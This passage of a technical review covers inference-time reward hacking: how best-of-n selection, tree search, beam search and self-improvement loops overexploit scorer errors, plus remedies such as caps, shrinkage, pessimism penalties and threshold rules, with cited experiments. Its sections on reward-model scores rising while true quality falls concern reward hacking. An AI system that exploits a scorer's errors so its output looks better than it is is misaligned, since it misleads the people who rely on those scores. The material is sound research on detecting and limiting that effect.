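On GSM8K the penalty removed most of the decline and raised the peak. It worked better when the network learned the reward model's own representation. Accuracy at n = 512 was 81.0% with that target, compared with 74.9% with a random network as the target and a penalty weight of 0.8.

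The network was trained only on GSM8K problems, so the other two columns show whether the penalty carries over to new tasks. The penalty helped on those tasks too, but the most accurate method did not use the reward model's score. This suggests that the reward model was of little use on those tasks, and that a different scorer might have helped more than any penalty.

The paper also proves that the penalty improves on best-of-n in a simplified setting where true values and scores are linear functions of an answer's features. Neither the proof nor the experiments cover the search for a rare, exceptional proposal. Correct solutions to school mathematics problems usually look ordinary, but the penalty would count against an excellent research idea that looked unusual, as such ideas might.

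### Tuning a rule with labelled candidates

HedgeTune, from *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models*, tunes a selection rule on a set of candidates whose true values are known. It looks for the setting at which a small increase no longer changes the expected true value. For best-of-n, this is the n that solves

∫₀¹ Q(u)(1 + n ln u)u^(n−1) du = 0,

which is the derivative of V(n) set to zero. For exponential weights on percentiles, the condition is that true value and percentile have zero covariance among the candidates the rule picks. If higher-ranked picks are still better on average, λ should go up, and if they are worse, it should come down.

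In one test, the researchers took 60,000 generated summaries and made the scores misleading only for the top 5%. With λ tuned this way, soft best-of-n had an average true value about 10% higher than ordinary best-of-n from around n = 50 onward. They also trained small reward models on the preferences of a larger one, which they treated as the truth. With some of the small models, true value rose and then fell as usual, and tuning λ found the peak. Other small models' scores conflicted with the larger model's from the start, and the best λ was zero, which means ignoring the score.

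The method relies on a theorem that the expected true value, V(n) in best-of-n, has at most one peak or trough as the setting changes. The paper states this for any bounded true value, but it can fail. Suppose 30% of programs scoring below the median are correct, 60% of those between the median and the 90th percentile, 20% of those between the 90th and 99th percentiles, and 90% of those in the top 1%. V(n) then rises to 47% at n = 3, falls to 38% at n = 19, and climbs again to 53% at n = 64. Someone who stopped at the first decline would choose n = 3.

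Gui and colleagues prove that V(n) has no more peaks and troughs than Q. Stopping at the first decline in V(n) is safe only if Q has a single peak. Averaging over prompts can give Q more than one peak even when every prompt has a single peak, for example if easy prompts peak early and hard ones late. Calculating V(n) for every n in the tested range, and separately for different kinds of prompt, avoids the problem.

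### Whether best-of-n is good enough

Two theoretical results, both co-authored by Adam Block, seem to conflict on whether any method can improve on plain best-of-n when n is well chosen.

Huang and colleagues assume that the scorer has a known root-mean-square error ε on ordinary candidates. They measure how far the expected true value of the selected candidate falls short of what an ideal rule would achieve. With the best choice of n, best-of-n guarantees a shortfall at most proportional to ε^(2/3), ignoring logarithmic factors. InferenceTimePessimism guarantees a shortfall at most proportional to ε, which they prove is the best guarantee any rule can give. If a better scorer reduced ε by a factor of 1,000, the guaranteed limit on the shortfall would fall by a factor of 100 for best-of-n and 1,000 for InferenceTimePessimism.

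Huang and colleagues also prove that the linear rule's performance never drops below a fixed level as n grows, whereas best-of-n can keep getting worse. Best-of-n matches the optimal rate if there is a modest limit on how strongly the ideal rule favours any single candidate. They expect that condition to fail for most language models.

Sriraman and Block measure success by win rate, the chance that the pick is better than a random candidate, and the scorer's error by the share of random pairs it ranks wrongly. By these measures, best-of-n with a well-chosen n is optimal up to a logarithmic factor, but it gets worse if n is too large. Picking from the top 1/M has an equally good guarantee that doesn't decline with n. They also construct cases where linear weights do worse than this rule by an arbitrarily large factor.

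The results are compatible because win rate doesn't measure how much better the pick is. A proposal worth 90 and a proposal worth 900 have the same win rate if both beat every ordinary candidate. Huang and colleagues' unfavourable cases for best-of-n involve rare candidates with very high true values. Missing one of these greatly reduces expected value but hardly affects the win rate.

The result that applies therefore depends on the purpose. Win rate is a reasonable goal for chat answers that people judge in pairs, so Sriraman and Block's conclusion applies there. Someone funding a research plan cares about how good the plan is, and a high win rate guarantees little about its quality. When candidates are simply right or wrong, expected value and win rate rise and fall together, and both papers find well-tuned best-of-n optimal.

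Both guarantees describe worst cases and leave out constants, so they don't establish which rule will do better on a given task. Sriraman and Block note that in Huang and colleagues' own experiments, best-of-n with the best choice of n mostly matched or beat the linear rule, or needed fewer samples to reach the same result. The linear rule's advantage was that a poor choice of n hurt its results less.

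### What happens with real reward models

Gui and colleagues' tests of 65 pairs of task and reward model, with 32 answers per prompt, are the best evidence on how often a cap on n is needed. In the six code-writing pairs where the reward model failed at the highest scores, a cap raised the share of correct picks by an average of 9.2 percentage points over always using n = 32. The average gain across all 65 pairs was 0.85 points. The six pairs account for almost all of that gain (6 × 9.2 / 65 ≈ 0.85), so the cap made practically no difference on average in the other 59.

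In most of the failures, performance didn't peak at a moderate n. One reward model, Eurus, was best at n = 2 and lost 5.9 points by n = 32. Three others were already doing harm at n = 2, and by n = 32 had lost between 7.6 and 17.1 points compared with a random pick. For those three, the right cap was n = 1, which in practice means finding another scorer.

Exponential weights on ranks did about as well as the cap, gaining 9.2 points in the six failing pairs and 0.68 points overall. The two rules were also nearly equal in the worked example.

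The best n also depends on the input format. When the reward model Tulu scored answers without the questions, its top-ranked mathematics answers got worse and the best n fell from 64 to 4, with a loss of 6 points by n = 256. Hiding only the question text, while keeping the usual chat format, produced no clear decline, so the change of format may have mattered more than the missing question.

Hsu and colleagues tested larger numbers of samples, up to n = 1,024, on GSM8K, MATH, and the mathematics and chemistry questions of MMLU, a multiple-choice benchmark. They generated answers with three language models and scored them with four reward models. As n grew, the accuracy of best-of-n and soft best-of-n typically improved at first and then declined, while the scores kept rising. InferenceTimePessimism avoided the decline but stopped improving early. Best-of-Tails also avoided it and reached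 higher accuracy than InferenceTimePessimism.

That problem looks more frequent than in Gui and colleagues' 65 pairs, where all six failures were in code generation and none in mathematics. The larger n probably explains part of the difference, since 32 samples rarely reach the top 0.1% of scores. Hsu and colleagues also included older and smaller reward models, such as OASST, whose accuracy fell from 79.3% to 71.5% on GSM8K in the caution experiments. Gui and colleagues couldn't run Best-of-Tails on their data, so there is no direct comparison with a tested cap.

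### How far a scorer's training data can take it

In 2022, Leo Gao, John Schulman and Jacob Hilton were the first to systematically measure the rise and fall in true quality, using a large reward model as a stand-in for human judgment. Quality rose roughly with the square root of the KL divergence from the original model, then declined. They found no clear formula for how the peak depends on the amount of data used to train the scorer.

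Aouad and colleagues supplied one in September 2026. If true values are normal with standard deviation σ, the gain over a random pick can't exceed

σ√(2 × min{K, ln(1 + 2pM)}).

M is the number of comparisons between answers in the scorer's training data (not the M of the top-fraction rule), and p is the share of possible answers relevant to a given prompt. K is the KL divergence, which for best-of-n is ln n − (n − 1)/n. For n = 1,000, K is 5.9 and the limit is 3.4 standard deviations, slightly above the 3.24 that a perfect scorer would achieve.

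Generating more candidates raises K but not the other term, so the training data eventually becomes the limit. The two terms are equal when n is roughly proportional to pM, so a team that doubles its training comparisons can consider about twice as many samples per prompt. The extra gain will be small, because increasing the number of comparisons from 600 to 300,000, the range in the experiments, raises √(ln M) by only 40%.

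The formula can't replace a test, because p is unknown in practice. It also assumes that true values are normally distributed, which excludes pools with rare, exceptional candidates. But the formula does show that a good n for one reward model can be too large for another trained on less data.

### A procedure

1. **Label complete pools.** Choose prompts typical of the intended use and generate k candidates for each, with k at least as large as the n under consideration. Score them in exactly the format that the system will use, and establish their true values.
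2. **Average by rank.** Sort each pool by score, lowest first, and average the true values at each rank across prompts. Call the averages r₁ to r_k. They are an estimate of Q.
3. **Calculate V(n) for every n up to k.** The candidate at rank j wins a random draw of n from the pool if the other n − 1 all come from the j − 1 candidates below it. Writing C(a, b) for the number of ways to choose b items from a, the estimate is V(n) = Σ r_j × C(j − 1, n − 1) / C(k, n).
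4. **Choose n on half of the prompts and check it on the other half.** The n with the highest estimate is itself the winner of a noisy comparison, so its estimate is probably too high.
5. **Subtract the cost of sampling.** In the points example with normal errors, going from 100 candidates to 1,000 raises the expected true value of the pick from 67.7 to 72.9. This is about 0.6 points for each additional hundred candidates.

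To illustrate the third step, suppose the candidates in pools of four have average true values of 20, 50, 80 and 40, ordered from lowest score to highest. V(1) is the plain average, 47.5. For n = 2, the weights on the four ranks are 0, 1/6, 2/6 and 3/6, so V(2) is 55. V(3) is 50 and V(4) is 40, so the best n is 2.

If V(n) rises throughout the tested range, and the second half of the prompts shows the same rise, plain best-of-n is the natural choice. This holds only up to the largest n tested, because rarer flaws may appear at larger n.

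If V(n) peaks within the range, the chooser can cap n at the peak or pick at random from the top 1/M of candidates by score. The ranks from the second step show which is better, because the average of the top k/M ranks estimates the value of the random pick. In the pool of four, a random pick from the top half is worth 60, compared with 55 for the best cap. Once n is several times M, more samples add almost nothing. If no n above 1 beats a random pick from all candidates, the chooser should replace the scorer.

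Calculating V(n) requires labels, and the spread of the scores can't replace them. Someone without labels can still limit the chance of choosing a candidate with one of the worst 1% of scoring errors to about 10%, either by picking at random from the top-scoring tenth or by using best-of-n with n around ten. In the programs example, this protection lowered the share of correct picks from 90% to 63% when the scorer was reliable. Labeling a few hundred candidates, mostly those with the highest scores, can show whether the protection is worth that loss.

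Under any selection rule, the estimate to report for the chosen candidate is the average true value of candidates at its rank, not its score. If candidates at that rank are worth 65 on average and the chosen candidate scored 86, the discount is 21 points.

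## Comparing candidates whose scores are not equally reliable

Best-of-n usually puts every candidate through the same scorer, but many choices are between candidates that were scored in different ways. A funder may have to choose between a software tool that passed 400 tests and a research plan that a language model rated from a one-page summary. Because those two scores deserve different amounts of trust, discounting them can change which candidate should win.

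Suppose true values have a standard normal prior. Candidate A scores 3 with an error standard deviation of 0.5, and candidate B scores 5 with an error standard deviation of 3. Shrinkage multiplies A's score by 1/(1 + 0.25) = 0.8 and B's by 1/(1 + 9) = 0.1. The posterior means are 2.4 and 0.5, so A is the better choice. The chance that B is truly better is less than 4%.

If B's errors are normal, B would overtake A with a score above 24. If they have heavier tails, B might never overtake A. Under a standard normal prior, B's posterior mean can't exceed the steepest slope of the error's log density. With a standard deviation of 3, that limit is 0.47 for Laplace errors and 0.67 for Student's t errors with 3 degrees of freedom. Both limits are below A's posterior mean, so no score could lift B above A.

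The reversal also assumes that both candidates have the same prior. If B came from a field where true values have a standard deviation of 3, its score would keep half of its value instead of a tenth. B's posterior mean would then be 2.5, slightly higher than A's.

### Solid and speculative projects in one pool

This problem gets worse as the pool grows. Suppose a funder estimates how many lives each of 30 projects would save per million dollars. The true effects are normally distributed with mean 0 and standard deviation 100. The errors are independent and normally distributed, with a standard deviation of 50 for 15 well-studied projects and 200 for 15 speculative ones.

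| Rule | Average true value of the pick |
|---|---|
| Highest estimate among all 30 | 89 |
| Highest estimate among the speculative projects | 78 |
| Highest estimate among the well-studied projects | 155 |
| Highest posterior mean among all 30 | 157 |

The highest estimate belongs to a speculative project 93% of the time. A funder who ignored the speculative projects would save 155 lives instead of 89, even though the two groups are equally good on average, because the speculative estimates contain too little information to identify the good projects. Shrinkage multiplies the well-studied estimates by 0.8 and the speculative ones by 0.2. The highest estimate then belongs to a well-studied project 93% of the time, and choosing it does only slightly better than ignoring the speculative group.

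These numbers depend heavily on assuming that true effects are equally spread out in both groups. If the speculative projects' true effects had a standard deviation of 150, the best-looking project in each group would save about the same number of lives on average. At 200, the best-looking speculative project would save 245 lives on average, and ignoring that group would be a serious mistake. People who favor speculative work often believe that its true effects vary this widely but, as before, we can't tell from the estimates alone whether they're right.

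It also matters whether the scoring errors are independent. If all the speculative projects rest on one doubtful assumption, their shared error raises or lowers the whole group's scores relative to the other group's.

### Choosing without a prior

A chooser without a prior cannot use shrinkage and may look for a simpler way to penalize unreliable scores. Azizzadenesheli, Dang and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Selection with Noisy Observations*, study how well such rules can do. In their model, true values are never negative and all come from the same unknown distribution. Scoring errors are normally distributed, with standard deviations that differ between candidates. The benchmark is the average true value a chooser with perfect foresight would get by always picking the best candidate.

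Picking the candidate with the highest score can do arbitrarily badly by this standard. Suppose 1,000 candidates have exponentially distributed true values with mean 1. The scorer is exact for 990 of them, but its errors on the other ten have a standard deviation of 1,000. One of those ten will almost always have the highest score, and its true value will average about 1, the same as a random pick. The best of the 1,000 candidates would average about 7.5.

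A natural repair is to subtract c standard deviations from each score, which resembles ranking charities by a lower percentile of their estimated effectiveness. With c = 3, the ten wild candidates win only about 1% of the time. But there are pools where every value of c fails. Suppose there are 100,000 candidates with an error standard deviation of 1,000, a hundred with 2, and one with an exact score:

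- Keeping out the wild group takes a c of about 4.5, which also subtracts 9 from each of the hundred moderately noisy scores. The best of those is usually only about 7, so the exactly scored candidate tends to win by default. It is worth 1 on average.
- With a much smaller c, the winner comes from the wild group and is also worth about 1.
- Picking the top scorer among the hundred would yield about 3.4.

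Azizzadenesheli and colleagues prove that this failure can be made arbitrarily severe, even when the true values have a light tail.

They propose a threshold rule instead:

1. Sort the candidates by error standard deviation, smallest first.
2. Draw a number α at random between 0 and 1.
3. Keep the fraction α of candidates with the smallest errors.
4. Pick the highest score among those.

In the pool with ten wild candidates, this rule excludes all ten 99% of the time and gets about 6.4 on average. The cutoff is random because whether an error is large depends on the spread of true values, which the chooser doesn't know. The chooser needs to know only the order of the error standard deviations, so ranking the scorers from most to least trustworthy is enough to use the rule.

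When reliable scores are a small minority, a variant for light-tailed true values keeps n^α candidates instead. In the pool with 100,000 wild candidates, the variant excludes all of them about 40% of the time, compared with 0.1% for the original rule.

If a share q of the candidates have small enough errors, the original rule is guaranteed to achieve at least q²/20 of perfect foresight. For 1,000 exponential candidates, "small enough" means a standard deviation of up to about 0.4. The guarantee is weak. In the pool with ten wild candidates, it guarantees only 0.37, less than a random pick would get. But it does show that the loss stays within a fixed factor as the pool grows, which isn't true of the other two rules. When too few candidates have small errors, even someone who knows the prior can't stay within a fixed factor of perfect foresight.

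The proof also assumes normal errors, so it doesn't cover a scorer that is usually precise but occasionally makes enormous mistakes. Azizzadenesheli and colleagues describe earlier work that allows any known error distribution with mean zero. In that work, a penalty tailored to each candidate's whole error distribution comes within a constant factor of the smallest possible worst-case regret. But a chooser who doesn't know the tail can't calculate that penalty. Someone with even a rough prior is probably better off with shrinkage, and the threshold rule is a fallback for those without one.

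### When poor candidates get the most erratic scores

These rules all require the chooser to know which scores are unreliable. The chooser cannot tell this from the candidates if the spread of the error depends on the true value, which the chooser is trying to find out.

In the earlier pool of generated programs, 30% are correct. Suppose the correct programs' scores are normally distributed with mean 1 and standard deviation 0.5, and the incorrect programs' scores are normally distributed with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. The scorer looks decent, since it ranks a correct program above an incorrect one 81% of the time.

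| n | Chance that the best-of-n pick is correct |
|---|---|
| 1 | 30% |
| 7 | 54% |
| 100 | 25% |
| 1,000 | 3% |

A program that scores 1.5 has a 62% chance of being correct, but one that scores 3 has only about a 3% chance. A score of 3 is four standard deviations above the mean for correct programs but only three above the mean for incorrect ones, and the pool contains more incorrect programs than correct ones.

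Gui and colleagues prove the general result for bounded true values. If a candidate with true value r has a normal error with standard deviation σ(r), the logarithm of the likelihood of score s is

−(s − r)² / 2σ(r)² − ln σ(r).

At very high scores, the term −s²/2σ(r)² dominates, because the other terms involving the true value grow at most in proportion to s. A candidate with an extreme score therefore most likely has the true value at which scoring errors are widest. As n grows, the average true value of the best-of-n pick approaches that value. If that value is below the pool's average, best-of-n selection eventually does worse than picking at random.

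In the simulations, true values were spread evenly around 0 with a standard deviation of 1. When errors were widest for the best candidates, best-of-n performed best at n = 512, the largest size tested, in all six settings. When errors were widest for the worst candidates, its performance clearly declined at larger n in four of the six. The largest decline was 1.94 standard deviations of true value, which left the selected candidate worse than a random one.

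Errors that grow in proportion to the size of an effect can cause the same problem. Suppose the true values of a set of plans range from −100 to 50, and a judge's errors are proportional to the size of the true value. The most harmful plans then have the most widely spread errors, and with enough candidates, one of those plans will usually get the top score.

AI judges of research proposals make more mistakes on weak proposals than on sound ones. *SoundnessBench* (2026) compares AI judges' verdicts with experts' verdicts on 327 proposals. On average, the AI judges approved 91% of the proposals that experts considered sound, but also 65% of those that experts considered weak. If 30% of a pool is sound, a proposal that such a judge approves still has only a 38% chance of being sound. A stricter prompt led the judges to reject 85% of the weak proposals, but their overall accuracy, measured by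 an average of F1 scores, rose only from 49% to 57%, which implies that they also rejected many sound ones.

This doesn't prove that the judges' errors vary more on weak proposals. A judge that adds the same number of points to every weak proposal would also approve too many of them, but without favoring them at the very top of the ranking. Telling the two cases apart requires the true values of top-scoring candidates.

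### Turning agreement rates into discounts

To compare candidates rated by different scorers, the chooser needs an estimate of how reliable each scorer is. Part of this can sometimes be calculated from the design of the measurement. For example, a pass rate near 50% has a standard error of about 16 percentage points with 10 independent tests and 2.5 points with 400. These figures don't include any error from tests that don't represent real use.

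For judges, the available figure is often an accuracy on pairs, meaning how often the judge prefers the better of two candidates. If true values and errors are normal, this accuracy determines the correlation ρ between score and true value:

accuracy = 1/2 + arcsin(ρ)/π.

The reliability is ρ². The next table applies it to the points example, in which true values have mean 50 and standard deviation 10.

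| Accuracy on random pairs | Reliability | Posterior mean for a score of 86 |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0% | 50 |
| 60% | 10% | 53 |
| 70% | 35% | 62 |
| 80% | 65% | 74 |
| 90% | 90% | 83 |

If a judge is right 60% of the time, its scores should lose about nine-tenths of their excess over the prior mean. This conversion from accuracy to discount doesn't account for the tail of the error distribution, so if errors are heavy-tailed, an extreme score could need an even larger discount.

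### Exact checkers and judges of research

Score reliability ranges from nearly perfect to nearly zero across the kinds of work that AI systems now produce. Computer-checked proofs are at the reliable end. A proof checker such as Lean accepts a formal proof only if every step follows from the axioms and earlier steps. If the true value is 1 for a valid proof of the stated theorem and 0 otherwise, the checker's verdict has essentially no scoring error and needs no discount. A system can therefore generate a million attempts and keep the one that passes without any winner's curse. The verdict doesn't cover whether the formal statement captures what people meant or whether the theorem is worth proving, and judgments about those questions have their own errors.

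Research proposals are near the other end. *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) tested whether AI models can predict which of two AI safety proposals experienced researchers prefer. Ten researchers rated 135 AI-generated proposals from 1 to 5, discussed their disagreements in pairs and revised their ratings. The benchmark consists of 92 pairs of proposals in which a researcher was strongly confident and rated the two at least two points apart. Other researchers' ratings agreed with that researcher's preference 77% of the time. The best model, Claude Fable 5, agreed 60% of the time, and the other models were statistically indistinguishable from guessing. With 92 pairs, guessing has a standard error of about 5 percentage points, so a small difference between two models is weak evidence that one is better.

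An accuracy of 60% would imply a reliability of about 10% if the labels were perfect, but another expert agrees with them only 77% of the time. Correcting for this raises the estimate of the model's reliability to about 13%, assuming that experts are equally reliable and make independent errors. A proposal that scores 86 then has a posterior mean of about 55.

Two features of the benchmark make that figure hard to transfer to other pools:

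- The pairs were unusually clear-cut, which makes the model look more reliable than it would on ordinary pairs. Before discussion and filtering, researchers agreed with one another only 53% of the time.
- The proposals had already survived several rounds of best-of-n selection by another model. This probably removed some of the worst ones, and a judge looks less reliable when the remaining candidates are similar in quality.

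The labels also record the researchers' preferences rather than how the research turned out. On the forum LessWrong, a commenter on the *TASTE* post objected that neither side had enough time or resources to form a considered opinion. The researchers spent about ten minutes on each proposal, including discussion. More effort did help Fable 5, whose accuracy rose from 48% at its lowest effort setting to 60% at its highest, and from 46% to 58% when it rated proposals one at a time, as a scorer in best-of-n does.

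Baig and colleagues also found that reversing the order of the two proposals changed some models' stated probabilities by up to 25 percentage points, and the models whose probabilities changed most tended to be less accurate. This check needs no labels, so a chooser can run it on any judge that compares candidates in pairs. A large change means that the scores are unreliable, but a small one doesn't rule out persistent errors.

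If the alternative is known to be worth 60, a score of 86 justifies choosing the proposal if it comes from a judge with 80% accuracy on random pairs, but not if it comes from a judge like Fable 5. A few more expert opinions on the proposal could therefore change the choice.

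## Discounting inside search, planning and self-improvement loops

In best-of-n, the chooser compares scores once. A planner or a self-improving agent selects many times, and each choice determines which candidates it considers next. A search that keeps an overrated first step spends the rest of its budget on continuations of that step, and a self-improvement loop that accepts an overrated program edits that program next. The discount therefore has to correct the final estimate and also keep scoring errors from misdirecting the search.

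### How the bias grows with depth

Planning programs often represent a series of choices as a tree whose leaves are complete, scored plans. The program values the root by working upward from the leaves, giving each node the highest value among its branches.

Suppose every node has three branches, every leaf has a true value of 0, and the leaf scores have independent errors with a standard deviation of 1. The root then gets the highest of all the leaf scores, as in best-of-n with n equal to the number of leaves.

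| Depth | Leaves | Average root value, normal error | Average root value, Student's t error, tail index 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 | 0.85 | 0.72 |
| 2 | 9 | 1.49 | 1.39 |
| 3 | 27 | 2.00 | 2.22 |
| 6 | 729 | 3.15 | 7.20 |

With normal errors, each extra level of the tree adds less bias than the one before, but with heavy-tailed Student's t errors, each extra level eventually multiplies the bias by about 1.44, the cube root of 3. Tests on shallow trees can fail to show this because the Student's t errors produce less bias than the normal errors at depths 1 and 2.

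In 1993, Thrun and Schwartz described this bias in reinforcement learning, where an agent repeatedly updates its estimate for one state using the highest estimate among the actions available in the next state.

The bias also misdirects the search. Suppose a program has searched one of the root's three branches two levels deeper than the others. That branch's nine leaves give it an average value of 1.49, while the other two branches average 0. The program will usually keep searching the deeper branch, even though all three are worthless.

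### Shrinking at the leaves or at the root

Shrinking each leaf's score before comparing the leaves solves both problems. Someone who knew that all the leaves were worth 0 would shrink every score to 0. In a more realistic tree, the true leaf values and the errors are both normally distributed with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, so each posterior mean is half the score. At depth 3, the highest raw score averages 2.83, but the leaf with that score is worth only 1.41 on average. If the program halves all 27 scores first, the root value averages the correct 1.41.

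Halving only the root value gives the same answer here, because halving every score doesn't change which one is highest. This shortcut fails when leaves need different discounts. If candidates A and B from the previous section are leaves of the same node, the search passes B's raw score of 5 up the tree and drops A. Correcting B's score to 0.5 at the root makes the estimate accurate, but the search has already dropped the better candidate, since A's posterior mean is 2.4.

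Heavy-tailed errors can cause the same loss even when every leaf has the same error distribution. In the earlier mixture example, the program would eliminate a leaf scoring 4 in favor of one scoring 8, although their posterior means were 1.97 and 0.55. Shrinking at the leaves is right for any error distribution, but with heavy-tailed errors the program needs to shrink scores using the full posterior-mean curve instead of a fixed fraction.

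The program should apply the discount only once. Halving the values again at the two intermediate levels would reduce the root estimate from 1.41 to 0.35.

### One score to select, another to evaluate

Double estimation corrects the estimate without a prior. The scorer gives each leaf two independent scores. The program uses the first scores to choose a path to a leaf, then reports that leaf's second score. In the tree of worthless leaves, the reported value averages 0 at every depth, because the error in a leaf's first score doesn't affect its second. This works for heavy-tailed errors as well as normal ones, as long as they average zero. But the bias returns if the program takes a maximum over second scores anywhere in the tree.

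Double estimation doesn't improve the choice of leaf. In the depth-3 tree with varying leaves, selecting on the first score finds a leaf worth 1.41 on average, and the second score also averages 1.41. Averaging both scores and then shrinking the results would find a leaf worth 1.63, so avoiding a prior loses 0.22 in true value. With heavy-tailed errors, the first score may select an ordinary leaf because of one huge error, and by the time the error shows up in the second score, the program has passed over better leaves.

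If half of the error variance is persistent, the second score in the worthless depth-3 tree still averages 1.00 instead of 0.

### Language-model search that falls behind plain sampling

In step-level beam search, a language model solving a mathematics problem writes several possible next steps, a verifier scores the resulting partial solutions, and the search continues from only the few with the highest scores. Yu, Li and Wang (2025), in *Scaling Flaws of Verifier-Guided Search in Mathematical Reasoning*, compared this with repeated sampling, in which the model writes complete solutions independently. They tested two 7-billion-parameter models, Mistral and DeepSeekMath, on the GSM8K and MATH benchmarks. One kind of verifier estimated the chance that a partial solution would reach the right answer, and the other judged whether its steps were correct.

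They measured coverage, the share of problems with at least one correct finished solution. The table shows the difference in coverage between search and sampling, in percentage points, for DeepSeekMath on MATH with the first kind of verifier. Level 5 problems are the hardest.

| Finished solutions per problem | Level 1 | Level 2 | Level 3 | Level 4 | Level 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | +11.6 | +23.0 | +21.3 | +17.7 | +7.0 |
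| 32 | −3.1 | −6.0 | −15.6 | −19.3 | −23.9 |

With 32 solutions, search was furthest behind on the hardest problems, where good guidance should matter most. When the training data contained no Level 5 problems, search's deficit on those problems grew to 32.8 points. The pattern appeared with both models, both benchmarks and both kinds of verifier.

Yu and colleagues also found that in 77% to 89% of the search's failures, the model had produced partial solutions that could still lead to the right answer, but the search discarded all of them at some step because of the verifier's scores. Choosing partial solutions at random, with higher-scoring ones more likely to be chosen, raised the share of steps that kept a usable one by 1.6 to 11.8 percentage points.

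Coverage is the right measure when someone can check every finished solution exactly, as with formal proofs. If the same verifier has to pick one final answer, the extra coverage would help less, so this experiment doesn't show that sampling gives better final answers. However, the search generated eight candidate steps for every solution it kept, so a comparison using equal amounts of computation would probably favour sampling more.

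### What a beam repairs

Joo and Klabjan (2026), in *Mitigating Over-Optimization in PRM-Guided Search in Mathematical Reasoning by Optimizing the Guide*, analyse how these failures build up. They call a partial solution viable if it can still reach the right answer. They assume that a verifier's score is the true value plus a bounded bias and an independent normal error, and derive a lower bound on the probability that the search drops every viable partial solution at a given step. This bound rises when viable partial solutions are scarce or when their true advantage is small compared with the error.

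For example, suppose one of 16 partial solutions is viable, and its true value is two standard deviations of the scoring error above the others. A search that keeps only the top scorer discards the viable solution 41% of the time, compared with 11% for a search that keeps the top four, because at least four others then have to outscore it. These losses compound, since the search can't recover what it has discarded. After five such steps, a viable solution has a 7% chance of surviving the first search and a 55% chance of surviving the second.

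A beam can help even when scoring errors aren't normally distributed. If errors are independent, one enormous error fills only one of the beam's four places. But the error can spread at the next step if continuations inherit it. In Joo and Klabjan's experiments, a partial solution's score is the average of its step scores, so an overrated early step raises the score of every continuation.

Correlated errors make the beam less reliable even within one step. Suppose the 15 bad solutions are five variants each of three mistaken ideas, and variants of the same idea get the same error. If one idea outscores the viable solution, its five variants fill all four places in the beam. The beam now fails 18% of the time, no better than keeping only the top scorer.

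Joo and Klabjan's "maximin" search subtracts a penalty that grows as the solutions it keeps become more similar. Four nearly identical solutions incur twice the penalty of four unrelated ones. The penalty relies on similar solutions having similar, bounded errors, so it protects against shared biases more than against isolated enormous errors.

With 16 solutions per problem, Qwen2.5-Math solved 72.4% of MATH-500 problems using ordinary step-scored search, 75.2% using best-of-n and 76.8% using maximin search. Across GSM8K and MATH-500, with two generators and two budgets, maximin changed the accuracy of step-scored search by −0.2 to +4.4 points. The paper's average improvement of 17% to 35% comes mostly from two competition sets of 30 problems each, where a few extra correct answers make a large relative difference.

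### A search that did not overrate its choices

Search doesn't always inflate its own estimates. In *Searching Beyond the Data*, Segan, Pysher and colleagues (2026) studied the online game Heroes of the Storm, in which two teams of five choose from 90 characters before a match. They trained a model to predict the winner from 1.9 million recorded drafts, then used tree search to find teams with a high predicted chance of winning. Of the resulting teams, 63% included a trio of characters that players had used together fewer than 25 times, compared with 5% of human teams.

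The researchers built simulated worlds in which every possible team had a known true value. When the search used those values instead of the model's estimates, its win probability rose by 1.6 points (95% interval 0.2 to 3.6), so the model's errors had made the search miss better teams. But when the researchers retrained the model inside such a world, its estimates for the chosen teams were 0.6 points too low on average (interval 1.8 too low to 0.2 too high).

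The training data may explain part of this. If a model's predictions match the average results of the teams that receive them, they are already posterior means and need no further discount. Segan and colleagues calculated the statistics for each training game from other games, and the model's predictions on later games were close to the average results. When a game's own result leaked into its statistics, the model became overconfident. Search then raised the model's score, but independent models gave the drafts lower scores.

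Correlation between errors may also reduce the bias. The model estimates a team's value partly from statistics about characters and pairs, so its errors for similar teams are probably correlated. An error common to all options doesn't favour any of them. In the worthless depth-3 tree, the bias falls from 2.00 to 1.00 if three-quarters of the error variance is common to all the leaves.

A winner's curse appeared in real games. The 10% of human teams with the largest predicted benefit from combining their characters had a win rate about 1.4 points lower than predicted. The gap was the same for common and rare teams, so penalizing rarity would not have targeted it. In the simulated worlds, banning rare trios made the search 2.2 to 2.7 points worse in most settings. Subtracting a penalty for disagreement among 20 models didn't improve the search either.

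The evidence is weaker for teams that search chose. People picked all the teams in the real games, and the simulation model's 90% intervals contained the true value for 63% to 89% of the search-chosen teams.

### Loops that keep whatever scores better

Self-improvement loops, which keep an edit if it scores better than the current version, have no fixed tree. Hu and Tang also ran a preregistered study of complete loops, in which the Qwen models rewrote their instructions for question classification, banking queries and school mathematics. The study covered four combinations of model and task, with eight runs for each version of the loop. Each run used the same selection tasks throughout. The final score exceeded accuracy on fresh tasks by 13 to 20 points with 16 selection tasks, and by 1 to 5 points with 256.

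They compared greedy acceptance, which keeps any measured improvement, with three stricter rules:

- **Bayesian threshold.** Accept if the measured gain and its posterior mean are both positive. With 16 selection tasks, runs ended 2.1 points below greedy acceptance on average, with a standard error of 1.1.
- **Select, then confirm.** Choose the best rewrite on half of the tasks, then accept it if it also beats the current version on the other half. These runs ended 1.6 points below greedy acceptance, with a standard error of 1.2.
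- **Significance test.** Accept only if the improvement is significant at the 5% level. This rule gave up 7.4 and 12.3 points in the two question-classification settings.

Select-then-confirm resembles double estimation, but each half had only eight tasks and the loop reused both halves in every generation. The confirming half therefore influenced which version survived, so its scores were no longer independent of selection.

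Hu and Tang suggest that greedy acceptance may already be cautious because of "lock-in", in which a lucky version's inflated score makes it hard to replace. Suppose the current version is truly worth 60 but was accepted with a score of 72, and new scores have normal errors with a standard deviation of 6. A rewrite truly worth 65 has a 12% chance of beating 72. If the loop rescored the current version before comparing the two, the rewrite's chance of winning would be 72%. For a harmful rewrite truly worth 55, the chance is 0.2% without rescoring and 28% with it.

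A high bar blocks harmful edits as well as useful ones, and after the first rewrite only 4% to 39% of rewrites were improvements. The results are consistent with lock-in but don't rule out other explanations. With 16 tasks, rewrites that replaced an already selected version overstated their gains by an average of 5.2 points, compared with a predicted 9.7 points for fresh tasks.

Applying the log-based discount described earlier to each accepted gain removed most of the average overstatement across 151 runs. Errors from −8.5 to +5.8 points remained in individual settings, because an error that all the rewrites share can't be detected from the logs. Both this discount and the Bayesian threshold use the normal formula, so neither is dependable for heavy-tailed errors.

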